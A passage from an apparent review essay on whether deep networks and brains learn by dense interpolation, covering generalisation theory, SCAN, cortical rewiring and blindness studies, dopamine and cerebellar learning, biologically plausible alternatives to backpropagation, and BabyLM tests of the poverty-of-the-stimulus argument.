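Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that there is a gap in the explanation many researchers now give, that training tends to find simple solutions and simple solutions generalise. The older theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. They show that the less the class can fit, the more reliable its successes are. The newer explanations apply the word "simplicity" to a property of one trained model, such as small weights or a short description. No theorem connects that property to accuracy on new cases, so calling it simplicity obscures the need for an argument that it helps models generalise.

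Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection also limits what Goldblum and colleagues' findings can explain. A bias towards short descriptions helps only if the patterns in the world have descriptions that are short in the same sense. This requirement makes the first condition on the list more exact. Hasson and colleagues don't specify how much structure is enough, or what kind.

### Do new cases really fall among the old ones?

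Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, challenge the idea that networks interpolate at all. They say a network interpolates on a new case only if that case falls within the convex hull of the training data. For points on a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

With many dimensions, almost every new case falls outside the hull of the examples. Suppose there are 199 examples, each with 500 independent measurements. On any one measurement, a new case has a 1 per cent chance of being higher or lower than all the examples, which would put it outside the hull. The chance that it avoids this on all 500 measurements is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. More data helps little. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that the number needed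 to keep new points inside the hull is roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 50 for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

Networks might interpolate between their internal representations instead of between raw pixels, so Balestriero and colleagues tested a trained image network that represents each picture by 512 numbers. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of new ImageNet pictures fell inside the hull. The share dropped to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and to about 1 per cent with 30. The researchers conclude that the hull is a poor guide to generalisation, since networks do well on pictures outside it.

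Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the earlier work measured interpolation in the wrong space. Points along a winding road between two towns all lie between the towns when measured along the road, but few lie on the straight line joining them. Similarly, a network's activity may vary in only a few ways, even if recording it takes many numbers.

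To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then compressed the activity of the last hidden layer from 128 numbers to as few as two. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve the network's accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of new images did fall inside the hull, but closeness to training examples predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did.

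Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create a false impression of interpolation. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and found that common methods of reducing data to two dimensions made the corners look intermingled. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is less likely to mislead because it preserved the networks' accuracy, but the test covered only small networks that sort images into ten classes.

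Given Bonnasse-Gahot's result, direct fit survives the hull argument, because Hasson and colleagues describe interpolation as a local process, like averaging over nearest neighbours. But if generalisation depends on closeness, and the network itself learns which cases are close, interpolation is only the last and easiest step. The harder part is building a space where the right cases are close together, and how well a network does that depends on its architecture and objective as well as on how much data it has.

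### Familiar parts in new combinations

Training can put the same word in a good or a bad place in that space, depending on the examples in which the word appears. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" and "walk around left", each with one correct sequence of actions. When they trained recurrent networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. One of their networks reached about 93 per cent after training on only 4 per cent of the commands. Direct fit predicts this, because the parts of each new command had already appeared in many similar training commands.

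In another test, the networks were trained on "jump" only on its own, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network then carried out commands such as "jump twice" correctly only 1.2 per cent of the time. A person would see "jump twice" as similar to "run twice", but when Lake and Baroni examined one of the networks, they found that it did not represent "jump" as close to any other command. The nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 out of a possible 1, whereas "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73.

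The network improved gradually as the training data included more combinations with "jump", whereas a learner that had grasped the rule for "twice" would not have needed these further examples. With 8 such combinations in the training data, the network got 38.3 per cent of the others right, rising to 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objects that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that a network that has seen "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. But this excuse doesn't apply to their length test, in which the networks had seen every word used in combination. The networks trained on commands that took up to 22 actions and were then tested on commands that took 24 to 48. The best network carried out 20.8 per cent of these correctly.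 Even when Lake and Baroni gave it the number of actions to produce, it reached only 60.2 per cent.

Lake and Baroni (2023) used both tests again in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, the work whose miniature languages Goodale and Mascarenhas later retested. They trained their network on SCAN in the same way, with words whose meanings kept changing. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.27 per cent for the same type of network with ordinary training. But it got every item wrong on the length test, and it also failed on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark.

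Lake and Baroni's explanation of the pattern agrees well with direct fit. Their method succeeds when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if its questions look nothing like its examples, but fails on new kinds of task. In effect, the network interpolates between tasks instead of between sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas's retest found a similar boundary at the output lengths covered in training.

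Large language models may acquire a similar ability without such special training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that, with their weights fixed, they can combine new concepts from examples in their input in cases where standard training of a network's weights fails. One suggested explanation is that predicting enough text amounts to practice on many small tasks. The failures on SCAN came from small networks trained only on artificial commands, so they don't set a limit for large language models. But it is much harder to tell whether a large model is extrapolating, because few problems clearly lie outside its training data. When it solves a problem that looks new, it may have learned a rule, or its training data may have covered similar problems densely enough that it didn't need one.

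### What the account leaves unexplained

Psychologists commonly distinguish System 1, which is fast and automatic, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Hasson and colleagues mean direct fit to explain only System 1, in which they include perception and the learning of grammar, though many linguists would dispute placing grammar learning there. They accept that people can also look for general rules, develop mathematics and logic, and deal with situations unlike any they have met before, and that these abilities seem out of reach for direct-fit models.

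They argue that System 2 must still arise from the same weights, since the brain has nothing else to build it from. Even if they are right, this doesn't explain how billions of fitted connections produce explicit knowledge, which they leave as a central question for future research. They also expect the boundary between System 1 and System 2 to shift. By 2020, networks were already translating languages and learning calculus, tasks that psychologists had once assigned to System 2.

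People spend years at school practising mathematics and logic, and Lake and Baroni's work suggests that systematic thinking may itself be a skill that comes from practice on many related problems. In their study, 25 adults learned an invented language from 14 examples and gave exactly the right answer to 80.7 per cent of new instructions. They were right 72.5 per cent of the time even when the answer had to be longer than any in the examples. But those adults had used language all their lives, and the network they were compared with had trained on 100,000 small language puzzles, which Lake and Baroni acknowledge is not how children learn.

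## Whether the brain uses a single learning algorithm

A human brain has more than enough adjustable connections for direct fit, but we can't infer from their number how the brain adjusts them. The argument that it uses one general method began with how the cortex looks under a microscope.

### The repeated circuit

Mountcastle inferred from anatomy that a visual area of the cortex differs from a touch area mainly in what it connects to. Nearly everywhere in the cortex, cells lie in six layers with similar connections. Signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, arrive mainly in layer 4. Cells in layers 2 and 3 send signals to other parts of the cortex, cells in layer 5 to structures below it, and cells in layer 6 back to the thalamus. Cells stacked in one narrow column tend to respond to the same thing, such as touch on one patch of skin.

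In 1980, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell measured this uniformity by counting the neurons beneath patches of cortical surface, each 750 square micrometres, in the mouse, rat, cat, monkey and human. They found about 110 neurons per patch in every area they examined except the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many. In 2008, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues disputed that the number is constant. They found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold across nine primate species and a tree shrew.

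Areas of the cortex also differ in the types of cells they contain. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted 23,822 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex, one visual and one motor, into 133 types based on the genes active in them. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one area. Even cells of the same broad class vary between areas. According to *Lhx2 Regulates Distinct Dendritic Architecture of Pyramidal Neurons across Primary Sensory Areas*, the main excitatory cells in the upper layers of the visual cortex have more compact dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) than those in the touch area, and need less current to fire.

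Gardner (2022), in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, looks beyond the cortex and concludes that no microcircuit is universal. He leaves open whether nervous systems share a small set of computations or whether evolution assembled each circuit ad hoc from common parts. When he asked attendees at a 2019 symposium, 90 per cent thought that circuits and computations were probably conserved across species. The evidence is weaker than the vote suggests, because, as Gardner notes, a standard handbook describes more than a hundred microcircuits but rarely the computations they perform.

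These differences rule out an identical circuit in every cortical area, but the areas could still share an update rule. Gradient descent, for example, can train two networks that differ in the number and type of their units. Anatomy alone can't show whether the cortex has a shared rule, so experimenters have tried giving a cortical area input it doesn't normally receive to see how it develops.

### Light in the auditory cortex

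Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eye to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the operation, which builds on earlier work in hamsters. The surgeon destroys the surface layers of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which sends their signals on to the auditory cortex.

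In normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that respond to similar angles cluster together, forming a map. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported such cells in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets, arranged in a similar but less orderly map. The long-range connections within the auditory cortex had also come to resemble those of visual cortex, even though the surgeons had not touched the cortex.

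In the same year, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use these signals. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound, showing the light where the normal hemisphere would process it. When they then showed the light on the other side, so that the signals went to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets still went to the spout for light. They could do so even after the researchers destroyed the remaining visual thalamus on the rewired side. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely eliminated their responses to the light but spared their responses to sound.

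Anna Roe, who worked with Sur on earlier rewiring experiments, recalls in *On curiosity, neuroscience, and building interdisciplinary bridges* that the results made her think of cortical columns as "ubiquitous and adaptable". Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, are much more sceptical. They say an area has truly reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, it carries out a computation it doesn't normally perform, and the rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour. The surgery supplied the new input and the orientation map looks like a new computation, but the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require information about angles, so the map may have contributed nothing to their behaviour.

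Von Melchner and colleagues also found that the ferrets could distinguish gratings of different fineness, which requires more than detection. But their acuity was lower than normal, and *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts the argument that such degraded vision is not the same ability as normal vision, achieved by another route.

Makin and Krakauer's explanation supports the uniform-cortex reading, perhaps more than they intend. They suggest that the auditory cortex could handle visual signals because it already shares a basic design with the visual cortex, in which input arrives in layer 4, excitatory loops amplify it, and inhibition between neighbours sharpens it. Sur and colleagues proposed something similar in their original report on the rewiring, that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the input. This is close to Mountcastle's claim but covers only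 sensory areas. Nobody knows whether directing visual fibres into the prefrontal cortex, which serves planning and control, would have had the same effect. None of these experiments measured how synapses changed, so they provide much more direct evidence about the circuit than about the learning rule.

### Visual cortex without vision

Blindness from birth is a natural version of the experiment. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had been blind from an early age while they read Braille and found activity in their primary visual cortex. A year later, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the cortex at the back of the head, and blind readers made about twice as many errors as they did with sham pulses. Bedny (2017), in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex*, describes "visual" areas in blind people that also respond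 to the grammatical structure of spoken sentences and to the difficulty of equations. If the same tissue can learn to see or to process grammar, its learning must be very general.

Makin and Krakauer reply that researchers have mistaken stronger use of existing capacities for new capacities. They give the example of mice in which a small stroke destroyed the patch of cortex that serves one whisker, and neighbouring cells seemed to take over its function. The number of cells tuned to that whisker did not increase, but cells that had responded to it before the stroke recovered. These cells responded more strongly when the experimenters plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on the one that remained.

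They apply the same reasoning to blindness. Much of the extra activity lies in higher visual areas, which also respond to touch and sound in sighted people. One such area responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people and to hand shapes felt with the fingers in blind people, so it deals with bodies in both groups. The magnetic pulses are hard to interpret, because they disrupted Braille reading more when applied over the visual cortex than over the touch area for the hand, and their effects spread through the brain. Children who gained sight through cataract surgery, some as old as 12, experienced visual illusions immediately, which would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex.

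Studies of deaf cats show the limits most directly, because researchers can temporarily switch off a brain area by cooling it. Deaf cats locate objects at the edge of their vision better than hearing cats do. Cooling a higher auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds removed this advantage, while cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on vision. In a related experiment, cooling a visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to do the task. The higher auditory area apparently still served to locate things but now used signals from the eyes, and it depended on visual areas for those signals.

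The reply is weaker for language and mathematics, because neither is a normal function of visual areas applied to a different kind of input. For these cases, Makin and Krakauer mainly argue that the experiments have too many confounds to be decisive. The *Neuroplasticity* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the question as unsettled.

Researchers in this debate mostly compare blind adults with sighted adults, as if the sighted brain showed what the cortex is like before experience alters it. Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* by scanning 475 infants about two weeks old, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults at rest. They measured how closely activity in the visual areas rose and fell together with activity elsewhere in the brain. In sighted adults, visual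 areas were linked more strongly to the areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, while in blind adults they were linked more strongly to the prefrontal cortex.

In the secondary visual areas, the infants' pattern of connections correlated more strongly with that of the blind adults (0.72) than with that of the sighted adults (0.52). In the primary visual cortex, the infants fell between the two adult groups. The infants were more like sighted adults in that their visual areas were not yet more strongly connected to the prefrontal cortex on the same side of the brain, as those of blind adults are. The finer matching of particular visual areas to particular prefrontal areas was less developed in the infants than in either group of adults.

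Visual experience therefore seems to shape the pattern found in sighted people, and blindness causes other changes. Makin and Krakauer can point out that the links to the prefrontal cortex are there from the start, so blind people need no new wiring to use them. Bedny, who also worked on the infant study, can answer that experience determines what those links come to do. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a 2026 review, describes an account that combines the two ideas, in which long-range connections limit what an area can become and experience selects among the possibilities. A general learning rule would fit this account well, but so would several rules working within the same wiring.

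### Different structures, different teaching signals

In 1999, the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that three large parts of the brain specialise in different kinds of learning. On his account, the cerebellum learns from errors, the basal ganglia (a group of structures beneath the cortex) learn from reward, and the cortex learns from regularities in its input without feedback about what is correct.

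The cerebellum's wiring is well suited to learning from errors. Each of its main output neurons, called Purkinje cells, receives over 100,000 weak inputs and one powerful one, the climbing fibre. In the standard theory, a climbing-fibre signal indicates an error and weakens the other inputs that were active shortly before it. Recordings in *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task* fit this theory. The dendrites of 82 per cent of Purkinje cells were more active after wrong decisions than after rewarded ones, whether the animal had chosen left or right.

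In the basal ganglia, the teaching signal is dopamine, a chemical that a small population of neurons releases over wide regions. Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons in monkeys given drops of fruit juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired in a burst at the cue instead. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), behaves the same way.

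Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the value of everything starts at 0. The first drop of juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the cue has a value of 1, but the monkey can't predict when the cue will appear, so the value just before it is still about 0. The error when the cue appears is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These errors match the burst, the lack of response and the drop.

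Dopamine also appears to cause learning. Animals learn little about a new cue if it is presented alongside one that already predicts the reward. Rescorla and Wagner's model implies this, because there is no prediction error left to learn from. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in rats at the moment the expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the new cue. The exact learning rule is still disputed. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes.

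The hippocampus, which people need to form memories of events, learns on a different timescale from the cortex. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need both a fast and a slow learning system. A network that trains only on new examples tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. They proposed that the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly and later replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mix of new and old experiences.

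Connections in the hippocampus can change very quickly. In 2017, Katie Bittner and colleagues showed that a neuron in the mouse hippocampus can start responding to a particular location after a single strong electrical event in its dendrites. Inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after the event became stronger, even if they had not helped the neuron fire. This is very unlike gradient descent, which usually makes a small change after each of many examples.

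Doya's division is too simple if taken literally, because dopamine also reaches the cortex, and cortical activity may itself carry errors. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* reports that activity in areas for object recognition changes over time much as it does in model networks that compute errors. But the teaching signals still differ, because an error from a climbing fibre, a reward error broadcast by dopamine and a single event in a hippocampal dendrite change synapses in different ways and over different lengths of time.

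### Why backpropagation is hard for neurons

If the cortex has many layers of processing, it faces the problem of how to change synapses that are far from the output. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it in artificial networks.

Suppose an input x passes through a weight w₁ to a hidden unit, then through a weight w₂ to give the output w₂w₁x. Let x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, with a target of 10. The output is 6, which is too low. Backpropagation gives the slope of the squared error with respect to w₁ as 2 × (6 − 10) × 3 × 1 = −24, so w₁ should rise. If w₂ is −3 instead, the output is −6, which is also too low, but the slope is 2 × (−6 − 10) × (−3) × 1 = 96, so w₁ should fall.

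At the first connection, the input and the hidden activity are the same in both cases, and the output is too low in both. The right change depends on w₂, the strength of a synapse further along the pathway. A computer can look up w₂, but a neuron has no known way to read it. This is called the weight transport problem.

Timing is another difficulty, because backpropagation first computes the output and then sends errors back, while neurons send signals in both directions all the time. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* explains that signals from higher areas could interfere with a neuron's response to the senses, and sensory signals could contaminate the error signals. Proposed solutions include keeping the feedback weak, sending it through separate neurons, and receiving it in a separate part of the same neuron.

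A brain could avoid all this by broadcasting a single number for how well things went, as dopamine seems to do. *Frozen algorithms* compares this to a tennis coach who only marks each serve out of 10. The player can improve by varying the serve and noticing which variations raise the mark, but can't easily tell what to change. With billions of neurons, learning from a single mark would be extremely slow. Much of the research therefore concerns how each neuron could receive its own error without exact backpropagation.

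One answer, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues tested in 2016, is to send errors back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward ones. If the feedback weight in the example is 1, the network raises w₁ in both cases, which is wrong when w₂ is −3. But w₂ also rises, because the hidden activity is positive and the output is too low. Once w₂ passes zero, the feedback pushes w₁ in the right direction. The forward weights adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that methods of this kind did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, but a year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came close to backpropagation's accuracy by training the feedback weights too.

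In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues proposed that feedback in the cortex may nudge each neuron's activity towards a better value, rather than carry errors as separate signals. Synapses would then change according to the difference between the activity with and without the nudge. Many different circuits could work this way, and the resulting changes would approximate the gradient using only information available at each synapse. They offered this as a hypothesis and did not claim that anyone had shown it to be true of the cortex.

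Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the brain may learn by a better method than backpropagation. In their scheme, called prospective configuration, the network's activity first settles into the pattern it should produce after learning, and then the weights change to make that pattern easier to reach. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon, but it has injured its ear and hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections that both expectations share, so the bear also comes to expect a weaker smell of salmon, although the smell hasn't changed. Under prospective configuration, the hidden activity falls first, which would make the predicted smell too weak, so the network strengthens the connection for smell while it weakens the one for sound.

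Song and colleagues report that their scheme disturbs existing knowledge less and reproduces patterns of learning seen in several experiments with people and animals. If they are right, the cortex could solve the same problem as backpropagation while making different changes to its weights. Similar behaviour in a brain and a network would then be poor evidence that they share an update rule.

### What happens at the synapses

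The most direct evidence comes from imaging living neurons while an animal learns. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. They compared two parts of the same type of neuron, the apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the cortex, and the basal dendrites, which spread out around the cell body. On basal dendrites, the synapses that grew stronger were those active when the neuron fired, which matches the classic rule associated with the psychologist Donald Hebb. On apical dendrites, the synapses that grew stronger were those active together with their neighbours on the same branch.

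Wright and colleagues then stopped the neurons from firing. Strengthening declined on the basal dendrites but continued on the apical ones, so the neurons were using at least two rules at once. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, a study in mice, also points to local interactions. It reports that synapses with synchronised activity occur in clusters and that their changes are partly competitive, so what happens at one synapse depends on those around it.

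Theorists are interested in the separate treatment of apical dendrites because feedback from higher areas arrives there, which makes them a likely place for individual teaching signals. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, looked for error-related signals in the uppermost apical branches of neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. They trained mice to lick a left or right spout depending on a tone, then moved both spouts to the right, so the left spout now blocked the old movement towards the right one. On trials that called for a right lick, the median share of misdirected licks rose from 6 to 42 per cent.

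After hitting the wrong spout, the mice tried again towards the correct one 54 per cent of the time. The upper dendrites were strongly active when the mice tried again, but not when they gave up. The cell bodies, by contrast, were most active on correct trials. A plain error signal would have appeared whether or not the mice tried again, so the dendrites seem to combine information about the error and its correction.

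The dendritic signal peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick reached the spout, too late to have caused the correction. Scheib and colleagues think it may help change synapses, perhaps in the neurons responsible for the movement, but they did not test this by blocking the signal. The signal also doesn't fit exact backpropagation very well, because backpropagation would send back an error whether or not the animal tried again.

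### How the three readings fare

The brain does not use a single learning rule if that means every synapse changes in the same way. Wright and colleagues found two rules within one type of neuron, and the cerebellum and hippocampus use others. All these local rules could still serve one overall method, such as reducing prediction errors. Supporting that claim would take evidence that the local changes add up to such a method, and the hippocampal rule doesn't obviously reduce any error.

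The uniform-cortex reading does better, but only in a less simple form. Cortical areas share a broad plan, and the ferret experiments suggest that at least the sensory areas can process one another's signals. But the areas differ in their excitatory cells, and the reading can no longer include a single learning rule. The same small set of rules could still operate in every area. Wright and colleagues imaged only the motor cortex, so testing this would mean repeating their measurements in areas for vision, touch and planning.

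The family reading allows several learning rules, since Hasson and colleagues expected the rules to vary. The hippocampus is harder for them to explain, because direct fit depends on dense data, and a neuron that begins to respond to a place after one event has learned from a single example. They could reply that the hippocampus only collects examples and that replay turns them into the dense data the cortex needs. Direct fit could then still explain the cortex, but the brain as a whole would depend on a second kind of learning.

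## How much must be built in before learning starts

Direct fit needs dense data, and children seem to get rather little language data. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies suggesting that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion words. According to BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, that is over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

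### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's case for an inborn language faculty rests on the shortage of evidence in the speech children hear. Linguists call it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and their favourite example is the yes/no question. To turn "the boy can leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A child could get this result by moving either the first auxiliary verb ("can", "is", "will") in the sentence or the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause. These rules give different results only for sentences such as "the boy who is smiling can leave". Moving the first auxiliary gives "is the boy who smiling can leave?", while moving the main one gives "can the boy who is smiling leave?"

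In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. The children made mistakes, but never the one the word-order rule predicts. Chomsky had argued that children hear too few such questions to learn this from experience, and so must start with a bias towards rules about the structure of phrases.

The argument also rests on the fact that parents seldom correct children's grammar. A child who wrongly believes that English allows two word orders will never hear a correct sentence that contradicts her. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can be sure of finding the right language from correct sentences alone, even within fairly simple families of languages.

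Gold's proof requires a learner to succeed whatever order the sentences arrive in. A learner that makes predictions can manage with less built in, because it can treat absence as evidence. Suppose it gives each of two word orders a probability of 0.5, but only one occurs. If those probabilities were right, that order would appear in 20 cases in a row only about once in a million times. Training a network to predict the next word therefore shifts probability away from the order that never appears.

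The argument that children need innate knowledge of grammar depends mostly on how rarely they hear the sentences that would teach them the right rule. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz complained that linguists had assumed these sentences were rare without checking, and they found plenty of examples in newspapers and other texts. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that such sentences are far too rare in speech to children for them to learn the rule that way. Researchers can now test what can be learned from a similar amount of language by training a network on it.

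### Grammar from a child's ration of words

Entrants to BabyLM train a language model on at most 10 million words, in the Strict-Small track, or 100 million, in the Strict track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. PoSH-Bench uses similar pairs but concentrates on the constructions that linguists cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. Bazin and colleagues collected these scores:

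| Learner | Training text | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, winner of the 2024 round | 10 million words | BLiMP | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | BLiMP | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | BLiMP | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 10 million words | PoSH-Bench | 65% |
| Individual adults | | BLiMP | About 90% |

GPT-BERT performs almost as well as people on ordinary grammar, and most of what it learns comes from the first 10 million words. But on question formation, GPT-2 barely does better than guessing, whatever text it trains on. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words of conversation with children. These networks also leaned towards the word-order rule, which children avoid.

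The latest round has not closed the gap. The leading Strict-Small entry on 8 September 2026, produced by Yang, Zhu and colleagues' automated research system, averaged 42.25 across nine measures of language ability and likeness to people (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). The official GPT-2 baseline averaged 37.38 (*Looped GPT-BERT*, 2026). On BLiMP, the ten entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67 and 73 per cent. The best English score on the competition's leaderboard in May was 80.75 per cent (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026).

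These figures are lower than GPT-BERT's partly because the rules have changed. When GPT-BERT won, entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked. Since 2025 they have been limited to ten passes, which is still generous compared with a child, who hears each sentence once. A version of GPT-BERT that the organisers trained on 10 million words under this limit scores 72 per cent. Even so, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in that year's Strict track beat the GPT-BERT baselines on average.

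Some entries also get help that no child has. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a large language model to summarise their training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Their entry ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. The summaries keep within the word limit, but the model that wrote them was trained on vastly more words than any child hears.

A success under fair conditions would prove that a learner with no inborn grammar can learn grammar from this much text, but a failure would show much less, because another general learner might succeed. Bazin and colleagues therefore conclude that the results neither refute Chomsky's argument nor establish it. Wilcox (2025) similarly concludes that networks in the first round learned robust generalisations from a human-scale dataset, but not yet by mechanisms plausible for people.

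Bazin and colleagues also report that GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of child conversation as on the same amount of Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently. That may be right, but BLiMP mostly covers constructions common in any kind of English, so it is a poor test of whether speech to children is especially useful for learning. Transcripts also omit the gestures, intonation and visible objects that help a child work out what a sentence means.

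### Languages that nobody speaks

If children have inborn expectations about grammar, some languages should be almost impossible for them to learn. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training GPT-2 models on altered versions of BabyLM's English text. They shuffled or reversed the words in some versions and put the verb's ending four words after the verb in another. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, predicting new text better after fewer training steps.

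Part of this result is trivial, because randomly shuffling a ten-word sentence, which has 3,628,800 possible orders, can add up to 22 bits of information that no learner could predict. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the hard languages were more complex or random, while the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

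Reversing the text is a fairer test because it loses no information. An ideal predictor would do equally well in both directions, so any difference must come from the learner. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version, but from only one training run each.

Tim Hunter raised a different objection in 2025. Kallini and colleagues compared the four-word rule with a rule that puts the ending directly after the verb. A learner can learn the second rule without knowing anything about phrases, so the comparison doesn't test for a preference for phrase structure, which is what Chomsky's argument concerns.

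The general finding has also not carried over well to other languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the same method to more languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. The models often learned the impossible version of a language more easily than the real one.

GPT-2 has biases, including one towards using nearby words. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that a preference for real languages is unsurprising in such models, since engineers designed them to learn those languages. For the same reason, such a preference wouldn't show that a learner can succeed without suitable biases. The comparison with children is also indirect, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language.

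### One child's video

Learning what words refer to may be easier than learning grammar. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. They paired video frames with some 37,500 transcribed utterances, and the network learned to give a frame and the words spoken at that moment similar internal representations.

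Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's video. It chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the pairings of words and video frames in training, accuracy fell to near chance. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against plain backgrounds, the network scored only about 35 per cent.

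Some psychologists think children need inborn assumptions about words, for instance that a new word names a whole object and not its colour or handle. The network learned many concrete nouns without these assumptions, so they aren't strictly necessary for those nouns. But it had other advantages, because the transcripts had already divided the speech into words and the camera pointed roughly where the child chose to face. If babies have an inborn tendency to look at useful things, the training data reflected it.

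### Thirty-five chicks

Experimenters can control everything a chick has ever seen. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used data from 35 chicks that co-author Justin Wood had hatched in darkness and raised separately. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed this object and an unfamiliar one from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. The chicks generally spent more time with the familiar object, even when it was shown from new viewpoints.

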